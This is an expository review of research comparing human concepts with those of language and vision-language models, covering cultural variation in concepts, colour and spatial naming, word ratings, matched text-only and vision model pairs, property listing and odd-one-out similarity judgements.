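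The forest alone doesn't seem to explain this. Majid and Nicole Kruspe later compared two other groups in the Malay Peninsula who speak related languages and live in similar forest. The Semaq Beri, who are hunter-gatherers, named smells about as consistently as colours, but the Semelai, who grow crops, did not. Their different ways of life may give them different reasons to pay attention to smell.

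Universalists reply that people react to smells in similar ways, whatever they call them. In 2022, Artin Arshamian, Majid and colleagues reported that culture explained only about 6% of the variation in how 225 people from nine cultures ranked ten smells by pleasantness. The molecule being smelled explained 41%, and personal taste explained 54%. But people can agree about which smells are pleasant without agreeing about which belong together. Someone could dislike both petrol and bat droppings and still not think of them as the same kind of smell.

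### Different penguins in the same language

Personal differences also affect the meanings of ordinary words. Marti and colleagues grouped people by their judgements about words such as "penguin". Xie and Alanwar report that the study found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people. If the groups were equal in size, two people chosen at random would share a meaning only about 7% to 19% of the time. The chance is higher if some meanings are more common than others. Grouping may also exaggerate the differences by separating people who differ only slightly.

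People tend to overlook these differences because they nearly always agree on which birds are penguins. Two people could talk about penguins for years without discovering that one thinks of them as typical birds and the other as something closer to seals.

When a difference causes trouble, people can agree on a description. In one experiment that Xie and Alanwar describe, pairs of people repeatedly discussed the same abstract figures. They began with long descriptions of a figure's posture and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The short name worked because of their earlier conversations. A model that learns the name without those conversations may not learn what the pair meant by it.

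People share much more at a coarser level, even across languages. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of 113 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They represented the words using three versions of BERT, each trained on only one of the languages, then fitted models to predict listeners' brain activity from these representations. Models fitted to speakers of one language also worked for speakers of the others, mostly in the same brain regions.

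The three versions of BERT had also learned somewhat similar structures. After the researchers rotated the models' representations to align them, the representations of matching sentences correlated at 0.115 on average, after comparison with untrained models. This is good evidence that some meaning survives translation. But the listeners were all following the same translated story, and they could all understand that a prince loves a rose without having the same concept of a rose.

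### Billions of drawings

Drawings can reveal differences in what people mean by the same word. Someone can say "phone" without specifying a smartphone or a landline, but to draw one they have to choose. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts by people in 236 countries and territories. The sketches came from an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw something while a neural network tries to recognise it.

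An algorithm grouped the drawings of each concept by how they looked. The typical concept had two groups. Doughnuts had one, pizzas had two (slices and whole pizzas) and watermelons had nine. Drawings of things that people experience through touch tended to fall into clearer groups.

The researchers then ranked the concepts by how similar they were to each other, once using the drawings and once using language models' representations of the words. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.098, so similarity between words predicts very little about similarity between drawings.

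This figure doesn't show that people have a separate set of visual concepts. Drawings of pizza slices were most similar to drawings of triangles, while drawings of whole pizzas ranked 284th. Presumably nobody thinks a slice of pizza is more like a triangle than like a pizza. The drawings therefore show which example comes to mind and what shape it has, but how similar two drawings are is a poor measure of how similar the concepts are.

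The comparison between countries is more informative. The researchers compared each pair of countries by their drawings, by the words in their main languages, and by their answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people about their beliefs and values. Similarities in drawings matched similarities in survey answers 32% more closely than similarities in words did. Based on their drawings, countries formed recognisable groups, such as South America and the English-speaking countries.

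Part of this advantage may come from a crude measure of language. Mexico and Argentina have the same main language, so comparing translated words can't reveal a difference between them. People in different countries may also draw different phones because they own different phones, which would be a difference in experience, though it could still lead to different concepts. The sample is also uneven, with 41% of the drawings coming from the United States. Even so, drawings of the same named things differed systematically between cultures, although the people who drew them had the same senses.

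### The conventions that models learn

It is hard to vary people's language while keeping everything else the same, but researchers can do this with artificial networks. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* describes a simulated brain that learned shades of blue and green. One version also learned labels like those in Russian, with different words for the blues and the same word for the greens. Compared with a version trained on the colours without these labels, it had slightly more artificial neurons in its visual areas that responded to only one shade of blue, and about 16 rather than about 6 that responded to more than one shade of green. This shows that words can change how a network represents the same visual input, but not that human brains work the same way.

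Vision-language models also name colours differently depending on the language. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed 957 colours to five small models (some of the paper's tables include a sixth). On a separate set of highly typical colours, the ones people agree about most, the models gave the same names as people 83% to 100% of the time. On a fuller range of colours, they matched mathematical models of human colour naming 64% to 83% of the time.

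The researchers then repeated the main test in nine other languages and counted the colour words that all the models used in each one. They found 21 in English and 22 in Chinese, but 13 in Spanish and only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. French speakers have more than seven colour words, so the low counts probably reflect how little French some of the models had learned. One model with weak French is enough to remove a word from the shared list.

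Gomez-Villa and colleagues also compared models from one family that processed images with the same encoder but had language models of different sizes, and found that they used colour words differently. How a model names what it sees therefore depends partly on its language model, so improving its vision won't necessarily make its colour categories more like those of a particular group of people.

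Spatial words give a clearer example of one language's conventions spreading to others. Lee and colleagues showed nine vision-language models computer-generated pictures of one object near another, and asked whether the first was in front of, behind, left of, or right of the second. Most models followed the English convention when asked in English. Lee and colleagues then tested GPT-4o in 109 languages.

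GPT-4o applied the English convention in Tamil and Hausa too. Its scores measure how far its answers departed from each convention, so lower scores mean a better fit. In Tamil, it scored 40.4 for the English convention and 55.2 for the Tamil one, and in Hausa, 41.0 for the English convention and 53.0 for the Hausa one. A picture shows where the objects are but not which convention a Tamil speaker would use to describe them, so GPT-4o's vision can't explain why it used the English one.

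The questions may be part of the problem, since the researchers translated them from English with Google's software. But even in English, all nine models did little better than chance when asked to answer from the viewpoint of another person in the picture or of the object itself. The study didn't test compass directions, so it doesn't show whether a model could adopt the habits of a Guugu Yimithirr speaker. Newer models may be more flexible.

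Models can lack variety even within one language. After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually give it alignment training, which uses human or AI feedback to make its answers more helpful and acceptable. Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu tested whether this training reduces conceptual diversity. They had models simulate many people, then compared the differences between the simulated people with the variation in each one's own answers. In a population with diverse concepts, people should differ from each other by more than their own inconsistency can explain.

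The researchers asked which colours go with which words and which concepts are most alike, two kinds of question for which they had human data. Models with alignment training generally showed less diversity than similar models without it. Xie and Alanwar, who cite this study, note that none of the models matched the diversity of a human population. The results don't show that alignment training makes a model's concepts less accurate, because a model could predict the average person's answers very well while giving almost no sign that people disagree.

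Adding cameras or microphones to a model would not by itself restore this variety. Human senses make some concepts much easier to learn and more useful than others, which helps explain why colour vocabularies around the world have so much in common. But people with the same senses still categorise colours differently in Spanish and Tsimane', describe directions differently in English and Tamil, and mean different things by "penguin" even when they speak the same language. There is therefore no single set of human concepts for a model to match, and anyone who uses human concepts to specify values for an AI system has to decide whose to use.

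## Language models with and without vision, tested on words

People's concepts vary, but researchers can average the answers of a large group and test whether training on images brings a model's word meanings closer to that average. The fairest test gives a language model and a vision-language model the same written question and no picture. The vision-language model then can't see the answer in an image, so any advantage must come from how developers built and trained it.

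### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate 4,442 English words, such as "hoof", "habit" and "humorous". They counted GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images too, although sources disagree about GPT-4. The models followed the same instructions as people in two earlier surveys, which had 829 and 3,500 participants.

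The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven were general, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is and how easy it is to picture. Six measured how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, including sensations inside the body. The other five measured how much people experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the legs or the mouth.

The models agreed with people most on the general dimensions, less on the senses and least on movement. Xu and colleagues also compared single runs of each model with individual people. For each model and dimension, they tested whether the model agreed with a person reliably less than two people agreed with each other, and counted the cases where it did not.

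| Type of dimension | Cases in which the model kept up with people |
|---|---|
| General | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

Comparing the models with individual people matters because people may agree less about movement than about the senses. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026), each participant's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at about 0.64 for the senses but only about 0.47 for actions. A model's low score for movement could therefore reflect disagreement among people, but Xu and colleagues' count allows for this, and the models still fell short.

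Another weakness of rating words on their own is that many words have several meanings. A wooden table and a data table have very different sensory associations. Trott and Bergen found that people who rate an ambiguous word by itself probably have its most common meaning in mind, and a model's rating might reflect a different one. When they put 112 such words into four sentences each, GPT-4's ratings matched people's reasonably well.

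The argument that vision matters is based on differences between the models. Ciaccio and Rinaldi explain that GPT-4 and Gemini did better than the text-only models on dimensions related to sight, particularly how concrete a thing is and how easy it is to picture. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, compared only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy things are to picture, and from 0.27 to 0.76 for sight. For movements of the foot and leg, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58.

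GPT-4 did better on almost every dimension, so the researchers tested whether it had improved most on those most closely related to sight. They used people's ratings to work out how closely each dimension is related to sight, and this correlated with GPT-4's improvement at 0.77. The correlation weakened or disappeared when they replaced sight with dimensions unrelated to it.

This fits the idea that images helped, but the models also differ in size, training text and later training. GPT-3.5 also had more room to improve on some dimensions than on others. Its correlation for pleasantness was already above 0.90, so GPT-4 couldn't have improved there as much as it did on how easy things are to picture. Gemini's results are also a reason for caution, because it had trained on images but didn't keep up with people on any of the six senses, including sight. All six successes for the senses and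 movement were GPT-4's.

### Adding vision to the same model

Comparing a vision-language model with the text-only model it was built on removes many of these differences. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested 30 models, including several such pairs. One test has 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin, whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The questions come without pictures, and guessing would score 25%.

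| Text-only model | Score | Vision-language model built on it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% |

The vision models scored an average of 2.32 percentage points higher than their text-only partners, which Yang and colleagues consider no clear advantage. But the vision model did better in all four pairs, and the average gain was larger on visual questions (2.7 points) than on the rest (1.4 points), so vision may have helped slightly. Other differences in training could also explain a gain this small. For instance, the smaller Qwen2-VL, unlike its text-only partner, had been trained to follow instructions.

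The best of the 30 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, while a small group of graduate students scored 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what current models can do. The models' much lower scores on visual questions are more revealing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 60% of these right and 92% of the others, whereas the students did almost equally well on both. Qwen-Max, a language model without vision, had the highest score on visual questions, 61%. Qwen-VL-Max, which has vision, scored 55%.

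Many of the visual questions require more than knowing what a word means. One asks which way the lower half of a 3 opens after a horizontal cut through the middle. A person can answer by picturing a 3, but a model could understand the word "three" and still fail. Training GPT-4o mini on some of the written questions raised its score on others from 58% to 79%, a far larger gain than vision produced in the matched pairs. The model may have learned how to handle these types of question rather than anything general about the senses. The same training did not significantly help the Qwen2 models.

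Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's representation of a sensory adjective is closer to that of a synonym than to that of an opposite, such as whether "small" is closer to "little" than to "big". The vision-language models generally did no better than their text-only counterparts. BERT, the old text-only model from the earlier colour studies, had the highest overall score, 72%. Models often placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", apparently because of the similar spelling, so the test is a poor measure of whether a model understands sweetness.

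Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) found a much larger benefit in *Grounded Concreteness*. They gave two of Meta's text-only Llama models and their vision-language counterparts standard tests of school science, reading and common sense, again without images. The vision-language model scored 77.5% against 68.0% in the smaller pair, and 85.5% against 78.8% in the larger one. The advantage was greatest on questions whose words people rate as most concrete. The larger vision-language model's ratings of word concreteness were also closer to people's than its text-only counterpart's were.

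We would expect this pattern if seeing apples helped a model to understand "apple" more than seeing anything could help it to understand "justice". However, the vision models were also larger, with 11 billion parameters against 8 billion and 90 billion against 70 billion. A more serious problem is that Meta said it had left the language model's parameters unchanged when it added vision, so that the new models would handle text as the old ones did. If that worked, the higher scores must come from something other than vision, such as different training in following instructions or differences in how the researchers ran the models.

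*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports the opposite result for Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL. The models rated how strongly nouns relate to 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, emotion and time. In the pair with 8 billion parameters, the text-only model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.703 on average, and the vision-language model's at 0.517. In the pair with 4 billion, the average correlations were 0.507 and 0.457 respectively.

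Chlapanis and colleagues warn that these pairs may also differ in their training data, training objectives and later training, so the result doesn't show that vision makes a model's ratings worse. It shows that a fairly small text-only model can rate words much as people do, even when several of the dimensions are sensory. This makes it less likely that GPT-3.5 did badly at rating how easy things are to picture simply because it had never seen an image.

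Studies that compare models with brain activity have given mixed results too. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) reports that vision-language models sometimes match the brain's responses to individual concept words better than text-only models do. But text-only models can match them better when researchers focus on information about experience. The paper therefore argues that researchers should test matched pairs of models on identical text.

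### What images and text both reveal

Vision might add little because images and text reveal much of the same information. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, a classifier learned each of 278 attributes, such as "lays eggs" and "is dangerous", from some of 1,854 objects and then predicted it for the rest. Image models trained with text did only very slightly better on this test than the best text-only model.

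| Model | Trained on | Score, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Images with text | 50.1 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 |
| Swin-V2 | Images without labels | 47.0 |
| SigLIP before training | Nothing | 15.4 |

On another set of attributes, which people had rated on a scale, text-only Gemma did best. More surprisingly, Swin-V2, which was given no object labels, did about as well as the language models on attributes that a picture doesn't show directly, such as what an object is for.

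Swin-V2 probably inferred taste and purpose from an object's kind rather than learning about them directly. Things that taste good are mostly foods, and foods tend to look alike, so a classifier that had learned to recognise food would often be right about taste. Blind people make a similar inference when they work out that a robin has feathers because it is a bird. Both images and text can reveal an object's kind, which predicts many of its other attributes, so a model that has learned the kinds from text may gain little from seeing them. Images should help most with facts that don't follow from an object's kind and that people seldom write down.

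### Listing what comes to mind

In property generation, a model lists properties of a concept itself instead of rating one it is given, so the task can show whether it produces the same properties as people. A person asked about art, for example, might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity.

Chlapanis and colleagues repeated an earlier property generation experiment with 21 models and 293 abstract nouns. In the original, ten people had listed four properties for each noun. Each model did the same ten times. Another model then sorted the models' answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and verbal associations.

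For each of the four categories, the researchers correlated how often a model and people mentioned it across all 293 nouns, then averaged the four correlations. This is stricter than comparing overall totals. Suppose half of people's properties for "adventure" are sensory and none for "theory" are, while a model does the reverse. The model mentions the senses as often as people do overall, but its correlation with people across the two nouns is −1.

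No model scored above 0.38, although the estimated human ceiling was about 0.97. Larger models did not reliably score higher. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people. They mentioned the senses and social life about as often as people did, but for different nouns. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, perhaps because their developers use overlapping text and similar training methods.

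Part of the gap could come from language, since the original participants answered in German and the models in English. But a second experiment, with different words, participants and categories, gave almost the same result. The best models reached about 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92. The gap doesn't seem to come from using a model to sort the answers either, since the average score changed by only 0.014 when two of the researchers sorted some of them.

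Chlapanis and colleagues also combined the answers of all 21 models, which should make them more varied than ten answers from one model, but the score was still only 0.39. They did this because the ceiling of 0.97 may seem unfair to a single model. It measures how well one group's combined answers predict another's, while ten answers from one model may be more like one person answering ten times, which would presumably score well below 0.97.

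Training models to be helpful seems to explain some of the gap. A version of Qwen3-8B without this training scored 0.45 and mentioned inner states more often, though it still gave far too many verbal associations. The comparison is imperfect because this version needed extra examples to do the task, and the choice of examples affected which properties it listed.

Vision did not help here either. With 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL scored 0.019 lower than its text-only partner, and with 8 billion it scored 0.100 lower. But abstract nouns are unlikely to show a benefit from vision. The models most often left out emotions and inner states, and a photograph of someone grieving doesn't give a model the feeling of grief. Chlapanis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which visual training brought models closer to people on concrete words but made little difference on abstract ones.

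### Having information and using it

The same 21 models did much better when they rated words. The best model's ratings had an average correlation with people's of about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models generally did better. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling in rating but only 32% in property generation.

The models therefore had information that they tended not to use unless prompted. A model might correctly rate a noun as strongly emotional when asked about emotion, but never mention emotion when listing associations with the noun. The blind people who knew that bananas are yellow but ignored colour when they compared fruit showed a similar gap.

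The gap may not reflect a difference in concepts. Someone writing an encyclopaedia entry on grief would also leave out many of the feelings and memories the word brings to mind, because they don't belong there. Models may respond to a request for properties in the same way. Chlapanis and colleagues varied the wording and the number of properties requested, and none of these changes closed the gap, but models might answer formally however the request is worded. Either way, a person who relies on a model's unprompted answers will get a different selection of considerations than other people would offer.

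The researchers also examined two versions of Google's Gemma 3 using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can recognise, such as emotion. To find relevant features, the researchers wrote sentences missing their final noun and recorded which features were active when the model was about to supply it. They then checked whether each feature was more active for nouns that people had rated highly on a dimension.

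For most dimensions, the best feature's activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features tracked people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. However, picking the best of many features can make the match look stronger than it is, and some of these features also responded to unrelated words.

Researchers can test what a feature does by setting it to a high value, which is called steering, and seeing how the model's answers change. Steering made the smaller Gemma model list more properties of the intended type, with increases ranging from 1.7% for the feature linked to magnitudes, such as time and quantity, to 14.7% for the one linked to social life. This suggests that the features influence what the model writes, rather than just being active at the same time. Steering doesn't make the model more human, because people don't mention social life more often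 for every noun. To answer more like people, the model would need to activate the feature for the right nouns by itself.

### Picturing what a text describes

A vision-language model could have a similar problem with what it learned from images. It might analyse a picture of two rectangles correctly but fail to use that ability when it reads a description of them. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) calls a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about images but handles text as a text-only model would. A strongly multimodal model also uses what it learned from images to understand text.

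To tell these apart, Singh and colleagues wrote short computer programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums. Each program lists the coordinates of every line in a mixed-up order, so the four sides of one shape may be far apart in the text. The model has to count the shapes of each kind that the program would draw. Counting them is easy from the drawing, but a model reading the code has to work out which lines join up and whether they form a rectangle or a trapezium.

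The researchers compared Qwen 2.5 and Mistral NeMo with the vision-language models built on them. Both vision-language models did well when given the drawing, but with only the code they did about as badly as the text-only models. Working through the problem in writing helped the models count the shapes but not tell the two kinds apart.

Singh and colleagues found no benefit from visual training in the models' representations either. They trained classifiers to read the number of each shape from a model's representations of the code, and these worked about equally well whether or not the model had been trained on images. They also tested how easily a model's representations of a text could be matched to a separate vision model's representations of the corresponding picture. The vision-language models had no advantage, even with ordinary photographs and captions. Qwen's developers had adjusted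 the language model itself during visual training, so its representations could have changed.

A further experiment suggests that the models could use more information about shape than they had learned from text. The researchers made two copies of a smaller Qwen vision-language model. One was given the drawing and the other was given the code. They trained the second copy to reproduce the internal state of the first, without instructing either to count. Afterwards, the copy given the code usually counted shapes better than the original models. It had trained on drawings with up to four shapes, but it also improved on drawings with up to eight.

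A model can learn to use visual representations when it reads, but ordinary visual training didn't teach these models to do so. The evidence comes from one artificial task, and the improved model had practised on very similar drawings. Few people could count the shapes just by reading the coordinates either, although they could sketch the shapes first. A description of a room would be a more natural test of whether a model pictures what it reads.

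### When the image and the text disagree

A vision-language model may rely mostly on words even when it is also given an image. Xie and Alanwar tested this by giving six models conflicting information about the position of a marker on a ruler. An image showed the marker as a sharp or blurred blob, and a sentence gave its position as an exact value or a range.

Suppose the marker is at 0.40 according to the image and at 0.50 according to the sentence. A model that answers 0.47 has weighted the image 0.3 and the sentence 0.7. As with sight and touch, the best weights depend on how reliable each source is, so a model should rely less on the image when it is blurrier.

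All six models adjusted their weights in the right direction, but not by enough. When the ideal weight on the image changed, the best model's weight changed by 82% as much and the worst model's by 11%. Between 39% and 78% of answers were exactly the middle of the range in the sentence, so a model with an average weight of 0.3 on the image may be copying the text most of the time and reading the image the rest of the time, rather than combining the two.

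In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar changed the colours of objects in photographs, such as by making a banana purple. They then asked the models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". The models gave the colour in the picture for 64% to 79% of clear images, but the word "banana" made them 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to do so. As the researchers drained the colour from the photographs, the word had a stronger relative effect in five of the six models.

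Some models that process sound have a stronger bias towards words. Xie and Alanwar describe a test in which the words of a recording contradict the voice, such as a young adult claiming to be elderly. Twelve models chose the answer that matched the words 64% of the time, and none chose the answer that matched the voice more than 31% of the time. This was partly because the models' audio encoders, which had learned to recognise speech, discarded details such as pitch. Other details reached the language model, but it didn't use them in its answers.

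Adding a camera or microphone therefore doesn't ensure that a model will learn much from it. During training, a model learns whatever helps it predict the right answer. If the words are usually enough to predict the answer, training does little to make the model use images or sound.

### Models trained on several kinds of input from the start

Most of the matched pairs are a language model and the same model with vision added later. A model trained on text and images together from the start might connect them more closely, since it wouldn't have to fit images into what it had already learned from text.

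Chlapanis and colleagues say the leading models of early 2026 were trained this way. The property generation experiment included three of them.

| Model | Average | Senses and movement | Inner states | Social life | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
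| Estimated human ceiling | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Learning from several kinds of input from the start was clearly not enough to make these models list the same kinds of properties as people. It may still have helped, but nobody outside the companies can check this by comparing GPT-5.4 with a version that learned from the same text without images. The models also had extensive training as helpful assistants, which seems to make a model's lists less like people's.

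A better test would be to train two models from scratch on the same text and give images to only one of them. Both should get the image captions, so that the model with images doesn't also have extra text. Researchers could then ask both models to rate words and list associations with them, including words for concrete things such as swans, where images are most likely to make a difference.

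## Judging which objects are alike

Rating a word or listing its properties involves one concept at a time. Asking people or models which objects are alike can reveal which features they rely on when the question doesn't mention any.

### The THINGS judgements

The psychologist Martin Hebart and his colleagues built THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In an online task, 12,340 people looked at photographs of three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 4.7 million choices.

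People weren't told what to base the choice on, so the third object sets the context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table. If it is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine instead.

There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of the objects, and people judged less than half a percent of them. To predict the rest, researchers fit a small set of dimensions to the choices. Each object has a weight of zero or more on each dimension. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights. If *s* is the similarity of a pair, the chance that people will choose that pair as most alike is *e*^*s* divided by the total of *e*^*s* for all three pairs. Here are some invented weights:

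| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The tomato and milk have a similarity of 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, and neither has anything in common with the table. The chance that people pair them and reject the table is *e*²/(*e*² + 1 + 1), or about 79%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 3, and tomato and wine have a similarity of 2. The chance of pairing the tomato with milk falls to 21%, and the chance of pairing milk with wine is 58%. The tomato is now the most likely odd one out, though its weights haven't changed.

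Removing a dimension shows how much a choice depends on it. Pairing milk with wine depends most on the drink dimension, without which the chance of that choice falls from 58% to 16%. Without the food dimension, the chance rises to 79%.

An algorithm starts with random weights and adjusts them to make people's choices as probable as possible. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. The researchers name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. The human choices produced 66 dimensions, including "animal-related", "valuable", "fluffy" and "red". These predict about 64% of choices the algorithm hasn't seen. Guessing would get 33%, and the highest achievable accuracy is only about 67%, because people often disagree about the same three objects.

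### What photographs added

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 got the objects' names and definitions, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 got the photographs. The researchers fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices and compared them with the human dimensions.

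| Measure | People | Gemini Pro Vision | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that match a human one | All 66 | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |
| Accuracy in predicting the same person's or model's group of choices | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy in sorting objects into categories | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| Match with brain activity, relative to the human dimensions | 100% | About 85% | About 60% |

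In the first row, any correlation above 0.4 counts as a match, which is fairly lenient. The second row shows that each model's choices follow a stable pattern, not that they agree with people's choices. Gemini's dimensions matched more of the human ones, but ChatGPT-3.5's were better for sorting objects into categories such as tools and furniture.

Both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. ChatGPT-3.5 had none for colour, whereas people had separate ones for white, red, black, green, yellow and orange. Gemini had more dimensions than ChatGPT-3.5 for shape and arrangement, such as roundness and being densely packed, but still had none for red or black. Access to the colours in the photographs wasn't enough to make Gemini use them as people did.

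The two models aren't a matched pair, and they also received different information during the test. Gemini saw photographs, while the other model read definitions, and a definition of a car doesn't include the colour of the car in the photograph. When Du and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.1 detailed descriptions of the photographs instead of definitions, dimensions for colour and spatial layout appeared. Some of Gemini's advantage may therefore come from knowing what was in the pictures rather than from having different concepts.

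The brain comparison has a similar problem. It used scans of four people looking at photographs of scenes, and the researchers used CLIP to estimate where each scene fell on each model's dimensions. CLIP learned from images and captions, so even ChatGPT-3.5's result depends partly on a model trained on images. The gap also depends on the method. When the researchers used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain, ChatGPT-3.5's did about 90% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's nearly matched the human ones.

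Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about text in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They studied LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only to predict text. They gave it definitions of objects, along with examples of other words and their definitions, and recorded its representation of each object just before it supplied the word. They then predicted that people would pair the two objects with the most similar representations.

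This method predicted 52.4% of people's choices in THINGS, a little over halfway from guessing to the human ceiling. An older method, which gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, predicted 43.5%. LLaMA3-70B's representations differed from people's judgements most on colour, then texture, then shape. When blind and sighted people sorted animals into piles, the differences between the two groups followed the same order. Xu and colleagues suggest that such information may be hard to learn from language, or missing from it altogether. But their model had no information about the particular photographs that people saw, so the test probably exaggerates how much information about colour the model lacked.

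Vision-language models that see the photographs don't necessarily do much better. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that three Qwen3-VL models matched 52% to 55% of human choices when they reasoned step by step. The comparison is rough because these models are smaller than LLaMA3-70B and had to give an answer, whereas Xu and colleagues computed LLaMA's choices from its representations. Still, it gives little reason to think that seeing the objects closes most of the gap.

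### The same choice for different reasons

Image models can also agree with people while relying on different features. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, an older network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They computed 20 million odd-one-out choices from its representations, then fitted dimensions to these choices and to the human ones. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, classified each dimension as visual (such as "round"), semantic (such as "food-related") or a mixture.

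Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. The two similarity matrices still correlated at 0.55. In many cases, the network and people made the same choice while relying mainly on different dimensions. For example, a person might pair two animals because both are animals, while a network might pair them because they have similar textures.

Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in content. One of the network's dimensions looked like "animal", but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high. A researcher who looked only at the highest-scoring photographs could easily have missed this.

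Sighted people therefore judge likeness mostly by what things are, even when looking at photographs. This makes it less surprising that a text-only model does fairly well, and suggests that more visual input could sometimes make a model's judgements less human. CLIP relied less on visual features than the other image networks, but still more than people did. These results come from image networks, though, and a vision-language model can also draw on what its language model has learned about kinds of object.

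### Does the structure survive a change of task?

If a person or model has a stable set of concepts, different ways of asking about similarity should give similar answers. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The researchers used lists of features from Dutch-speaking Belgians, and asked Americans either to choose which of two things was more like a third or to rate how similar two things were.

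The researchers turned each set of answers into a map that places similar things close together. Any two of the human maps shared between 72% and 96% of the variation in their distances, despite the differences in task and language. The map from GPT-3's ratings of pairs shared less than half of the variation with its maps from the other two tasks, and accounted for only 14% of the variation in the human map from the three-item task.

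This is weaker evidence that GPT-3's concepts are incoherent than it sounds. The maps made from its feature lists and from its choices among three items shared 72%, as much as the least similar pair of human maps. Most of the mismatch came from its ratings, and it may have been bad at using a rating scale. The human maps mostly separated tools from reptiles and showed little detail within each group, so they could agree closely even if people's concept of a lizard changed from task to task.

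Newer models still give different answers depending on the method. Du and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to choose which objects were alike, and also computed choices from its representations. The similarity matrices from the two methods correlated at only 0.55. For Qwen2-VL the correlation was 0.38, but its representations came only from the part that processes images, so its language model may account for some of the difference. The largest Qwen3-VL model that E and colleagues tested agreed with 37% of human choices when it answered immediately and 55% when it reasoned first.

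These findings show that the way researchers question a model can greatly change how human its judgements seem. They don't show whether the models of late 2026 would fail the original test, because neither study compared the same three tasks. Ogg et al. (2024) found that GPT-4 captured the similarity of meanings well, but none of the models they tested reproduced the variation between people.

### Teaching vision models what people find similar

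Besides giving a model more to see, researchers can bring its judgements closer to people's by training it on human judgements. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a vision model's size and design hardly affected its agreement with people. But when the researchers reweighted and combined models' existing features to fit one set of human judgements, agreement also improved on two other sets. The models apparently had much of the necessary information already, but weighted it differently than people do.

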